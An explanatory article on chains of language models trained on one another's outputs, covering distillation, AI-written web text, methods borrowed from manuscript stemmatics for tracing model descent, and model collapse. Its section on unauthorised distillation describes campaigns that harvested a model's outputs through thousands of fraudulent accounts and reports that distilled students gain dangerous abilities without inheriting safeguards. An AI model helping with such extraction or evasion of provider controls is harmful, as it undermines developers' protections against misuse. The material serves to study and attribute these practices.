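# How errors and value shifts pass through chains of AI models trained on each other's outputs, and how the chains can be reconstructed

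## Models trained on the outputs of other models

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of example text. Before 2022, people had written almost all of that text. Models now write a good deal of it, so a new model often learns from an older model's output, and the older model may have learned from the output of one before it.

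Such chains raise two questions. The first is which of a model's mistakes, biases and preferences reappear in the models trained on its text, and whether they fade or grow over successive steps. The second is whether an outsider who can examine only the finished models can work out which learned from which. The answers depend a lot on how the text got from one model into the next.

### The stages of training

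Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens, mostly from web crawls, and produces a base model, which can continue any text but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

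Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction, called an adapter, that is added to them. The correction to a weight matrix $W$ is the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension of $BA$ is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

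Token probabilities also give researchers their standard measure of how well a model predicts a given text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ of that text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

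### How output becomes training data

The most direct route is distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the customary names, calling the model that produces the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common recipe. The teacher $T$ answers each prompt in a set $x_1, \dots, x_N$, giving $y_i = T(x_i)$, and a base student $S_0$ is then fine-tuned on the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$.

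A developer who owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These contain much more information per position than the single token the teacher sampled. Customers of a commercial service usually get only the text, so distillation between companies mostly uses text.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as widely used and legitimate, and notes that the leading laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Some developers also openly use outputs from other organisations' models. Jang, Kim and colleagues' *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 2, an openly documented model whose developers fine-tuned it on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o.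 Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* reports a newer case, in which the American laboratory Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then used text from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, to start fine-tuning it.

Synthetic corpora are collections of text that developers have a model write for training: exercises with solutions, textbook chapters, imaginary conversations. Developers want text of a certain kind, and any resemblance between the trained model and the model that wrote the text is a side effect. The distinction between this and distillation is loose. Rawat and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi models, best known for training on machine-written textbook material, as products of distillation. As an extreme example, Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Xiaomi had Anthropic's model Claude write both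 the developer's request and the assistant's reply in conversations meant for training.

A model can also shape a student without writing any of its training text. Preference optimisation needs a judge to pick the better answer, and reinforcement learning needs one to score answers. A model can do both jobs for much less money than people can. Anthropic's February statement describes prompts from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as a reward model, the component that supplies the scores in reinforcement learning. Its September report adds that Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, used Claude to score and filter training data. The student learns from the judge's choices, so if the judge scores long answers too highly, the student will drift towards long answers without ever seeing the judge's own writing. A search of the student's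 prose for traces of the judge's style could easily miss the connection.

The last route can happen without anyone deciding to train on another model's outputs. People publish machine-written text on the web, crawlers collect it, and it ends up in the pre-training data of later models. The developer of the new model generally doesn't know which model wrote which page.

### How much of the web models write

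Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made the largest measurement so far of how much web text models produce. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They ran detectors over the pages and corrected the counts with a statistical model of how often each detector misses AI text or flags human text in different languages and kinds of site. In August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

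Other estimates differ, partly because they cover different sets of pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new English pages, those the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* covers old and new English pages together and gives a figure of 9% for June 2026. In Pew's July 2026 sample, the figure was also 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

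The gap between Pew's 9% and the 24% of Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain, since both groups sampled Common Crawl and used the same open detector from the company Pangram. Pew reports the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay's team also estimated how many it missed and left out pages with under 500 characters of main text. Pew sampled only English pages, which should have raised its figure, because Visokay's team found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. The level of AI text is best treated as uncertain by a factor of two or three, and its rise as settled.

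These figures are also shares of web pages, and the share of AI text in training data can differ. Developers filter and reweight a crawl before they train on it, and AI text is unevenly spread across sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected tier, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% in the least connected, which is mostly small businesses and personal sites. The two least connected tiers account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since late 2021. A filter that favours well-linked sites would therefore let in less AI text than the headline figure suggests, though still a lot by the standards of 2022.

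Dolezal and colleagues also found that pages they classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about double (0.70 against 0.34). They found no statistically significant evidence that months with more AI text also had more false statements or a narrower range of writing styles. Models trained on crawled web pages therefore seem to receive content that is narrower in meaning and more positive in tone. This narrowing is one reason people worry about model collapse, the loss of rare content over repeated rounds of training on generated data.

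### Weight descent and data descent

"Model B comes from model A" can mean two things. In weight descent, B starts as a copy of A's parameters, which someone trains further. In data descent, B learns from text that A generated, without copying any parameters.

A model can inherit its weights from one model and its training text from another. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, together with six smaller models distilled from it. Two of the six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (the figures are billions of parameters), began as copies of models in the Qwen2.5-Math series by the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek fine-tuned the copies on text that R1 generated, so they have no single parent.

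Jang and colleagues assembled twelve public models that various groups had made by training these two distilled models further. Ten of the twelve went through reinforcement-style training with no new text from R1, while the other two were trained on R1's answers again. R1's habits of syntax were still recognisable in all twelve, although R1 could influence the ten only through the weights copied from their distilled parents, which had themselves learned from R1's outputs.

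Public records cover the two kinds very unequally. Horwitz and colleagues have mapped the contents of Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, in what they call the Model Atlas. According to manlius, who writes a newsletter on complex systems, each point on the map is a model, and each link shows that one model was made from another by fine-tuning, adding an adapter, quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) or merging (combining the weights of several models into one). Because a merged model has several parents, the map is a network rather than a tree. The map starts with the base models that uploaders declare. Many uploaders declare nothing, so Horwitz's team infers missing links from similarities in weights and from upload times.

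All of these transformations act on copied parameters. Such a map places DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen under Qwen2.5-Math but doesn't show that it also learned from text generated by R1. This omission matters more as a few base models come to dominate. Sequoia Capital, citing the ATOM report, puts Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models at 69% in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Many models built from Qwen's weights may now carry whatever Qwen picked up from other models' text.

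Experimenters who build chains on purpose have to choose between the two kinds of descent too. Write $\theta_n$ for the weights of the model at generation $n$, and $D_n$ for the text it produces. In a restarted chain every generation begins again from the same base model $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_n = \text{Train}(\theta_0, D_{n-1})$$

In a continued chain, training goes on from the previous generation's weights:

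$$\theta_n = \text{Train}(\theta_{n-1}, D_{n-1})$$

If a bias introduced at the start of a restarted chain is still there after ten generations, it must have passed through the text ten times. In a continued chain, it may have stayed in the weights because nothing in the later data trained it away. But all the models in a restarted chain share a base, so two of them can resemble each other because of that base rather than because one was trained on the other's outputs.

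### Unauthorised distillation

OLMo 2 and the R1 family can be traced because their developers disclosed how they trained them. Much of the training on other models' outputs is probably undocumented, and the best evidence for this comes from the companies whose models produced those outputs.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 23 February Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and over 23 million to Moonshot in the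 same months. On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an operation, under way by early July, to extract its models' internal reasoning. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) identifies the accused company as Moonshot.

People disagree about whether this is theft. Toner notes that the American companies treat it as a breach of contract, because it violates their terms of service. A Chinese reply, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and objects to describing it in terms of national security. The dispute matters for tracing which models descend from which mainly because a laboratory that distils without permission has strong reason not to disclose it.

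In February Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, which is good evidence of who sent the queries. The number of exchanges is weaker evidence of what a student model was trained on, since a laboratory may discard most of what it collects. In Alibaba's case, Anthropic also states that the transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, everyone who fine-tunes one of those models starts from weights trained partly on Claude's outputs.

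Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, a model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contained little on those subjects. It says the safeguards that stop Claude from giving such help do not transfer. If both claims hold, a distilled model can gain abilities well beyond the topics of its training text without inheriting the original model's restraint.

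Chains of more than one step may already exist without any record. Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of harvesting Claude's outputs, and Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start Inkling's fine-tuning. Anthropic didn't specify in its February statement which Kimi models were trained on those outputs. If K2.5 was one of them, Claude is two steps upstream of Inkling, linked only through training data, and Thinking Machines may not have known.

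To test a method for identifying teacher models, Rawat and colleagues needed models that had certainly not already learned from one another, and they judged that most leading models might have. They chose model families from different American companies, where legal constraints limit distillation from competitors. They also included Qwen models for breadth, but acknowledged that they could not rule out earlier distillation as easily for those.

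## The view that shared errors reveal descent: the method of manuscript scholars

Philologists, who study and edit old texts, faced the problem of undocumented descent long before AI researchers did. Almost no classical author's own manuscript survives, and the scribes who made later copies rarely recorded which manuscript they copied from. An editor who wants to recover the author's wording has to work out from the copies alone which descends from which. Philologists do this by looking for shared mistakes, because two copies with the same odd error probably got it from the same source. The family tree an editor infers this way is called a stemma.

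Scholars often name the method after the German classicist Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), though he contributed little to its central idea. In Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), Paolo Trovato dates the method to 1872, when Gaston Paris published his edition of the Old French *Life of Saint Alexis*. Paris was the first editor to systematically apply the principle that only shared errors establish families of copies. In 1927, Paul Maas condensed the method into a short, almost algorithmic treatise, *Textkritik*.

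### The method step by step

The editor first collates the copies, lining them up word by word and listing every place where they differ. A copy's wording at a given place is called its reading. The editor then tries to decide which reading at each place is original and which are errors. "Error" here covers any departure from the original, including a copyist's deliberate improvements.

This sorting matters because shared correct readings prove nothing about descent. If ten copyists work separately from the author's manuscript and all of them get line 12 right, their copies agree in line 12 although none of them saw another's work. A little probability makes the difference between correct readings and errors precise. Let $q$ be the chance that a copyist makes a particular error at a particular place. Suppose two copies come from one lost manuscript and reproduce it faithfully. Then both have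 the error with probability $q$, because the mistake only had to happen once. If they come from separate lines of copying, the mistake had to happen twice, with probability $q^2$. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the agreement favours a shared source:

$$\text{shared error: } \frac{q}{q^2} = \frac{1}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{shared correct reading: } \frac{1-q}{(1-q)^2} = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

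For an error with a 1% chance, the first ratio is 100 and the second is about 1.01.

Editors who treat shared correct readings as evidence of descent can be badly misled. John Manly and Edith Rickert spent some twenty years on the manuscripts of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* and, in 1940, published a classification that used all agreements, including those in readings that might be correct. One Oxford manuscript, Christ Church 152, seemed to change its relatives from tale to tale. Bordalejo and Robinson, in *Manuscripts with few significant introduced variants*, suggest a simpler explanation. The manuscript often agrees with two very good early ones, Hengwrt and Ellesmere, and the three look like a family because they all accurately preserve wording from the ancestor of the whole tradition.

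An error that can serve as evidence of descent is called a significant error. According to Paolo Chiesa, in Roelli's handbook, two copyists must be unlikely to make such an error independently, and a later copyist must be unlikely to correct it. His example is the *Apocolocyntosis*, Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts, now in St Gallen, London and Valenciennes. Where Seneca wrote *ac talibus* ("and such"), the London and Valenciennes manuscripts both have *actibus*, which makes no sense in the passage. Chiesa concludes that both descend from a lost manuscript that had this mistake. The two manuscripts also share *nimium* ("too much") in place of *mimum* ("mime"), but any copyist might swap a rare word for a common one that looks like it, so he gives that agreement no weight on its own. Philologists call the independent appearance of the same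 error polygenesis.

All three manuscripts have a form of *fama* ("fame") where the sense requires *Faba*, part of the name of a lowbrow farce. So all three descend from a copy that already had this error. Philologists call such a copy the archetype. It is the earliest text an editor can reconstruct from the surviving copies, and it isn't the author's original.

The other two manuscripts were not copied from the St Gallen manuscript, although it is the oldest of the three and so the natural candidate for an ancestor. It garbles *missurus erat resonante* into *missurus fratrae sonante*, while the other two have the right words, which their copyists could hardly have recovered from the nonsense. The University of Zurich's *Error*, an entry in an online lexicon of the field, calls an error separative if it shows one copy to be independent of another, and conjunctive if it joins copies into a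 family.

The editor then sets aside any copy whose source also survives, because such a copy has its source's errors plus some of its own and can't tell the editor anything more about the original. Someone who only wants to know who copied whom would keep it on the tree. Finally, the editor draws the stemma, by convention using Greek letters for lost manuscripts that the errors imply.

### A worked example

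This example compares five copies of a text, A to E, at eight places numbered in the order they appear. A cross marks an error and a dot marks the original reading. The error at place 4 is an easy slip, and the other seven are hard to make and hard to correct.

| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | × | · | · | · | · |
| B | × | × | × | · | · | · | · | · |
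| C | · | · | · | × | × | × | × | · |
| D | · | · | · | · | × | × | × | × |
| E | × | × | × | · | × | × | × | · |

The reconstruction starts without E. A and B share three significant errors, so they descend from a manuscript, α, that had all three. C and D share three others, so they descend from another manuscript, β. No error appears in every copy, so there is no evidence here of an archetype between the original and the two families.

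Place 4 doesn't fit, since A agrees with C there. If every error arises once and nobody corrects it, any two groups of copies that share errors must either be nested or not overlap. The group {A, C} partly overlaps both {A, B} and {C, D}. Six significant errors support the two families and one easy slip conflicts with them, so the copyists of A and C probably made that slip independently.

Within each family, one manuscript might be a direct copy of the other. D can't be the source of C, because C lacks D's error at place 8. D could be a copy of C, though, because the only error in C that D lacks is the easy slip at place 4, which D's copyist might have noticed and corrected. A could also be a copy of B, since B has no error that A lacks. In that case, α and B are the same manuscript. Eight places are enough to establish the two families but not to settle direct descent within them. An editor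 would look for more separative errors or turn to the age of the manuscripts.

E has the significant errors of both families. If its copyist had used a single manuscript, he would have had to make three of the other family's errors by chance. He far more likely began with a manuscript of A and B's family and changed to one of C and D's family somewhere between places 3 and 5, perhaps because the first was incomplete. The second manuscript was probably not D, since E lacks D's error at place 8.

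```
               original
              /        \
             α          β
           / | \      / | \
          A  B  \    /  C  D
                 \  /
                  E
```

### Contamination and coincidence

Descent from more than one source, as in E, is called contamination, and Maas thought it fatal to the strict form of the method. His best-known sentence, in English translation, is "No specific has yet been discovered against contamination," where "specific" means a remedy. E is a mild case, because its errors fall into two blocks that reveal the change of source. Suppose instead that its copyist had kept a manuscript of each family open and taken the better reading at every place. E would then have none of the six errors. It would look like the best copy, perhaps even the ancestor of the others, and no shared error would show where it came from.

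Chiesa replies that an editor should investigate contamination like any other historical event and treat the family tree as a model of what usually happens, which concedes a good deal. This approach works where the copyist corrected inconsistently or left some errors in, as most copyists probably did, but Maas was right about copyists who corrected thoroughly.

The Italian classicist Giorgio Pasquali reviewed *Textkritik* in 1929 and expanded the review into a large book in 1934. According to Textual Scholarship's *Stemmatics*, he disagreed especially with a different assumption, that every tradition must descend from a single archetype. Authors revise their work, and copies of two versions may both keep circulating, so two conflicting readings can both be original. *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma* (Kapitan, 2025) quotes the philologist Alberto Vàrvaro, who says that editors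 before Pasquali used the stemma as a formula for reconstructing the original mechanically, while Pasquali saw it as a summary of the text's history, which the editor still has to investigate. Pasquali's attitude would also serve people trying to trace the descent of AI models.

Coincident agreement, as at place 4, is a more tractable problem than contamination. If $q_i$ is the chance that a copyist makes a given slip at place $i$, two unrelated copies should share about

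$$\sum_i q_i^2$$

such slips by accident. Over 1,000 places with a 10% chance each, that comes to ten shared errors between copies that have nothing to do with each other. With a 0.1% chance each, it comes to one thousandth of an error. This is why editors put so much effort into judging which slips are easy. Bordalejo and Robinson distrust such judgements when an editor makes them in advance. They collate every word of every copy and call a variant significant if it belongs to a set of variants that recur, again and again, in the same group of manuscripts. Coincidences scatter, while inherited errors keep the same company. The two approaches can work together, but a recurring pattern is safer evidence than an editor's sense of what a tired scribe might do.

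Bordalejo and Robinson also point out that some copies are too accurate to place, a difficulty they think earlier scholars missed. Robinson studied the 46 manuscripts of *Svipdagsmál*, a pair of Old Norse poems. External evidence linked fourteen of them as source and copy, so he could check his results. He sorted almost all of them into five groups, but six fitted nowhere. The copyists of these six, and the copyists before them, had made so few mistakes that there were hardly any errors to connect them with other manuscripts. The six might represent a single line of descent or six separate ones.

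### Bédier and the two-branched trees

Joseph Bédier, a pupil of Gaston Paris, made the attack that most divided the field. In 1890 he edited a short medieval French poem, the *Lai de l'ombre*, and drew a stemma with two main branches. Paris proposed three in his review of the edition. By the time Bédier returned to the poem in 1913, he had noticed that nearly every published stemma divided into exactly two branches at the top. An editor with three independent branches has to accept a reading that two of them share, but an editor with only two is free to choose whenever they disagree. Bédier concluded that editors unconsciously preferred stemmas that left them this freedom.

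The excess of two-branched trees has less embarrassing explanations. Three copies can all descend separately from the archetype in only one way, but there are three ways for two of them to share a further ancestor. The loss of one branch also turns a three-branched tradition into a two-branched one. And an editor with three real branches can wrongly merge two of them by misjudging a single agreement. We should therefore expect too many two-branched trees even from editors with no wish for freedom, though this doesn't show that Bédier was wrong about every editor. He also applied his scepticism inconsistently. Giovanni Palumbo points out in Roelli's handbook that Bédier accepted another scholar's two-branched stemma of the *Song of Roland* as true and based his own edition on it.

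Bédier made two further criticisms that matter more for tracing models, where nobody needs a majority vote to restore an author's wording. He observed, and Palumbo agrees, that shared errors identify small, recent groups of copies well but do much worse at the top of the tree, because obvious errors become scarcer closer to the original. Bédier also found the method circular, because the editor needs to know which readings are errors to draw the stemma, and then uses the stemma to decide which readings are original. In his introduction to the handbook, Philipp Roelli accepts that editors go round in a circle, but says that they understand the text better with each pass, so the process is more like a spiral. That is a fair description of how good editors work, and it explains why he thinks programs are nowhere near producing a stemma from a pile of scanned manuscripts.

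### What computers add

Most programs for building stemmas come from evolutionary biology, where the problem is much the same. They generally use all the variants without identifying which ones are errors.

Parsimony means choosing the tree that needs the fewest changes. Copies A to D in the example can be split into two pairs in three ways. If A is paired with B and C with D, the eight places need nine changes, one at each place except place 4, where the slip has to happen twice. Pairing A with C raises the total to 14, because the six significant errors now need two changes each, although place 4 needs only one. Pairing A with D gives 15. So parsimony finds the right families even when no one has marked which error was an easy slip.

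The program can miss contamination, as E shows. E has both sets of errors, so it fits between the two pairs without raising the total above nine changes. Because the tree has no marked starting point, an unwary reader could mistake E for the common ancestor. Adding the original readings as a sixth text raises the smallest possible total to 12, because three of E's errors must arise twice wherever E is placed. Those three extra changes are evidence of contamination, and the program can detect them only if someone supplies the original readings. The original readings also give the tree a root, the point from which all the copying started.

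Neighbour-joining builds a tree from the distances between copies, measured by counting the places where each pair differs. It joins the pair that is closest after allowing for how far each copy is from all the others, replaces the pair with a single point, and repeats until the tree is complete. It is fast, but turning the readings into distances loses the information about which errors two copies share. Network methods such as NeighborNet can show groupings that don't fit a single tree. Where some places group A with B and others group A with C, the drawing has a box instead of a fork. The box shows a conflict, but not whether contamination or coincidence caused it.

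Contamination is especially severe in the New Testament, which survives in thousands of manuscripts whose copyists often compared several sources. Gerd Mink developed the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method in Münster to deal with it. Scholars first measure how often each pair of copies agree. At each place where the copies differ, they also judge which reading gave rise to which. If copy A has the earlier reading more often than copy B, A is treated as a potential ancestor of B. Scholars then look for the smallest set of potential ancestors that accounts for all of a copy's readings. This method can give one copy several ancestors, which an ordinary stemma can't do without special treatment. But the direction of descent depends on many human judgements about individual readings, so Bédier's worry about circularity applies here too.

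To test how well the programs work, researchers had volunteers make artificial traditions, because nobody knows the true tree for real manuscripts. For a challenge whose results came out in 2007, the University of Helsinki recruited 17 people to copy out by hand an old Finnish poem about the death of Bishop Henry, some of them from others' copies. The organisers then withheld some of the copies to imitate the loss of real manuscripts. They called this set Heinrichi. Colleagues elsewhere provided two more sets, one made from an English translation of the German poem *Parzival* and the other from a French translation of an essay by Stig Dagerman, *Notre besoin*.

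The University of Helsinki scored each proposed tree by taking the copies three at a time. For copies X, Y and Z, the tree earns a point if it agrees with the true tree about which of X and Y is closer to Z, and half a point if only one of the two trees has a tie. A graph with no links would score slightly above 50%, which serves as the baseline.

| Method | Heinrichi | *Parzival* | *Notre besoin* |
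|---|---|---|---|
| RHM | 76.0% | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Parsimony | 74.4% | 77.8% | 74.5% |
| Neighbour-joining | 64.4% | 81.5% | 76.2% |
| n-gram clustering | 64.4% | 79.3% | 66.4% |
| NeighborNet | 59.1% | 77.8% | 70.2% |
| CompLearn | 52.7% | 81.5% | 70.6% |

RHM resembles parsimony but measures change by how well a compression program can shrink the texts. CompLearn also uses compression, while n-gram clustering compares the short strings of characters or words that texts share. According to the University of Helsinki's *RHM*, Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä, two of the organisers, argued in 2009 that RHM and parsimony give the best results but take a lot of computing time. The table supports them on Heinrichi, where parsimony leads neighbour-joining by ten points. Neighbour-joining is ahead of parsimony on the other two sets, and its average over all three is only a point and a half lower.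 The organisers also invented RHM themselves and ran it for comparison outside the competition. Three small sets are too few to decide between these methods.

The direction of copying is harder to recover than the shape of the tree. On a later release of the Heinrichi data, neighbour-joining, which does not infer direction, scored 67.9% for shape and 58.5% for direction. The challenge also included a real tradition, the 52 surviving versions of the Latin *Legend of St Henry*. The University of Helsinki reports that an expert judged neither of the two entries for it "plausible and useful". A parsimony program did better on the *Svipdagsmál* manuscripts in the early 1990s, when the evolutionary biologist Robert O'Hara used it to recover all the major groups that Robinson had found. Kapitan advises treating a computer-made stemma as a starting point for research, and the scores support this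 advice.

### From manuscripts to models

Investigators can apply the method to language models by treating each question as a place in the text, each model as a copy and each wrong answer as an error. A probe is a question that an investigator puts to several models to compare their answers. In *STEMMA*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) draw the same parallel for their test of model ancestry, which discards every question that the source model answers correctly.

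In some ways models are easier to work with than manuscripts. For questions of fact or arithmetic, an answer key identifies the errors before anyone has drawn a tree, which removes the circularity that Bédier complained about. An investigator can also keep asking a model new questions, whereas the editor of a 900-word legend can't get more text. New questions help when a copy has too few errors to place in the tree, because a strong model may make almost no mistakes on an easy test but will make some on a harder one.

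Values have no correct answers against which to identify errors. If two models both prefer caution to candour, they could have inherited the preference, or it could be what most developers aim for. The investigator can instead use the base model as the reference and count a departure from its answer as an error. This works well in a restarted chain, where every generation begins from the same known weights, but less well for models with different bases. Even with a shared base, nearly all fine-tuning makes models more polite and more inclined to refuse dangerous requests. Such common shifts are like the slip at place 4, and only an unusual shift is good evidence of descent.

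A more serious problem with applying the manuscript method to models is that models generalise. A copyist's error stays at its place in the text. A student model, however, learns from its teacher's answers to one set of prompts and then answers others, so a teacher's mistake can reappear in answers to questions that were not in the training data, or disappear because the student's other training outweighs it. Errors also come in clusters. A student that has picked up one false belief about how to convert units, for example, may get fifty questions wrong in the same way as its teacher. Counting those as fifty independent errors would greatly overstate the evidence of descent, since the teacher passed on only one mistake.

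Contamination is normal in models, whereas philologists could treat it as a complication. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen has two parents, and both had learned from web pages by many authors. Developers also often check generated answers and discard the wrong ones before training on the rest. Like the careful copyist who worked from two manuscripts, they remove the errors that would have identified the teacher.

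## The view that repeated training on generated data erases rare content

Errors can reveal which models were trained on which others' outputs only if they survive repeated training, and many researchers expect model collapse to leave little intact after a long chain. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this. It describes an early stage, in which a model loses the least common content of the original data (the tails of the distribution), and a late stage, in which its output varies little and bears little resemblance to that data.

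If this view is right, some of the best evidence that one model descends from another may be among the first to disappear. A mistake that few other models would make is strong evidence of descent, but it often concerns an obscure subject, and such subjects seldom come up in a sample of the teacher's text.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute most of the damage to finite sampling. A training set is a finite sample of what the teacher model could have written, so it misses something. This error would vanish if every generation of models wrote an unlimited amount of text.

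A second error arises when a model is too simple to represent its training data. Suppose the data form two separate clusters and the model can represent only one. It will stretch that one cluster across both and generate many examples in the empty space between them. Without other errors, this would happen only once, because the next model could copy the single cluster perfectly.

The remaining source of error is imperfect training. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce prediction error, tends to reach some solutions rather than others, and the quantity it minimises may not be quite what the developer wants. A model can therefore be wrong even with unlimited data and enough capacity.

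In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) emphasise the limits of models more than small samples. They trained image generators on photographs of flowers, then repeatedly retrained them only on pictures the generators had produced. The pictures drifted away from the photographs, and classifiers trained on the generated pictures got worse at recognising real flowers. This disagreement matters in practice because larger samples reduce only the sampling error.

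### What sampling alone removes

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's passages mentions a certain fact, and the next model trains on 1,000 passages. The chance that none of them mentions it is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Now suppose that the chain only resamples, so each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set. A fact that is missing from one training set then has a frequency of zero and can't return. If the fact does appear, its frequency may change, perhaps to two in 1,000, and the next sample can still miss it. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

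Averaged over many such chains, the fact's frequency stays at one in 1,000, because the fact becomes more common in a few chains and disappears from the rest. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a chain eventually repeats a single item forever. Each item's chance of being the one repeated equals its original frequency, so our fact would be that item in one chain out of 1,000.

Their other calculation concerns a Gaussian, or bell curve. Each generation fits a curve to $M$ numbers drawn from the previous curve. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance (the spread), because it measures distances from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does:

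$$E[\sigma^2_{n+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2_n$$

With 100 numbers per generation, the curve keeps on average 0.99 of its variance each time, and $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of it after 100 generations. A typical chain keeps less, about 0.13, because a few unusually wide curves pull up the average. A standard correction removes the underestimate, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually goes to zero. After 100 generations, the centre of the curve has also moved, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, and to a different place in every chain.

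Language models generalise as well as resample, so a model may give some probability to a fact that its training text left out, and in a restarted chain the base model may already contain that fact. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of rare content falls below a set fraction of its original level, and allows for coverage to recover between rounds.

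Real training sets are also far larger than 1,000 passages, so they preserve rarer facts. But ordinary text has a long tail of ever rarer facts, so some will always be near the threshold. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites theoretical work in which training on generated data cuts this tail off instead of thinning it evenly.

### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which lowered its mean perplexity from 115 to 34. They cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. Each new model trained on the previous model's continuations and wrote its own, for nine generations. They ran each chain five times.

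Later models did 20 to 28 perplexity points worse on real Wikipedia text when no original data was kept. In another arm, the researchers added a random 10% of the original data at every generation, and performance fell only slightly. The models in that arm also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the difference may not be due to the original data alone, though that data very probably helped.

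The researchers also used the model trained on real text to score the passages that later generations wrote. It assigned high probability to more and more of them, as expected if rare content was being lost. But there was also a growing tail of passages that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Collapse therefore creates errors as well as removing content, and later models could inherit these errors, which may help in tracing a long chain.

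Repetition is a common fault in generated text, so the team also tried penalising it. Perplexity doubled.

A weakness of the experiment is that it generated text with beam search, which kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step and output the best one at the end. This favours common wording in every generation, even without sampling error. The experiment shows that a chain's output can degrade badly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples.

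Later papers make stronger claims about the danger. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that adding a small, fixed share of real data is not enough to stop it. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof of "strong model collapse", in which adding training data can stop improving a model when as little as 0.1% of the data is generated. A model can stop improving with more data without getting worse from one generation to the next, so these claims need not conflict with the 10% arm. Nine generations are also too few to show whether a slow loss ever levels off. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites other work in which enough human data prevented or weakened collapse.

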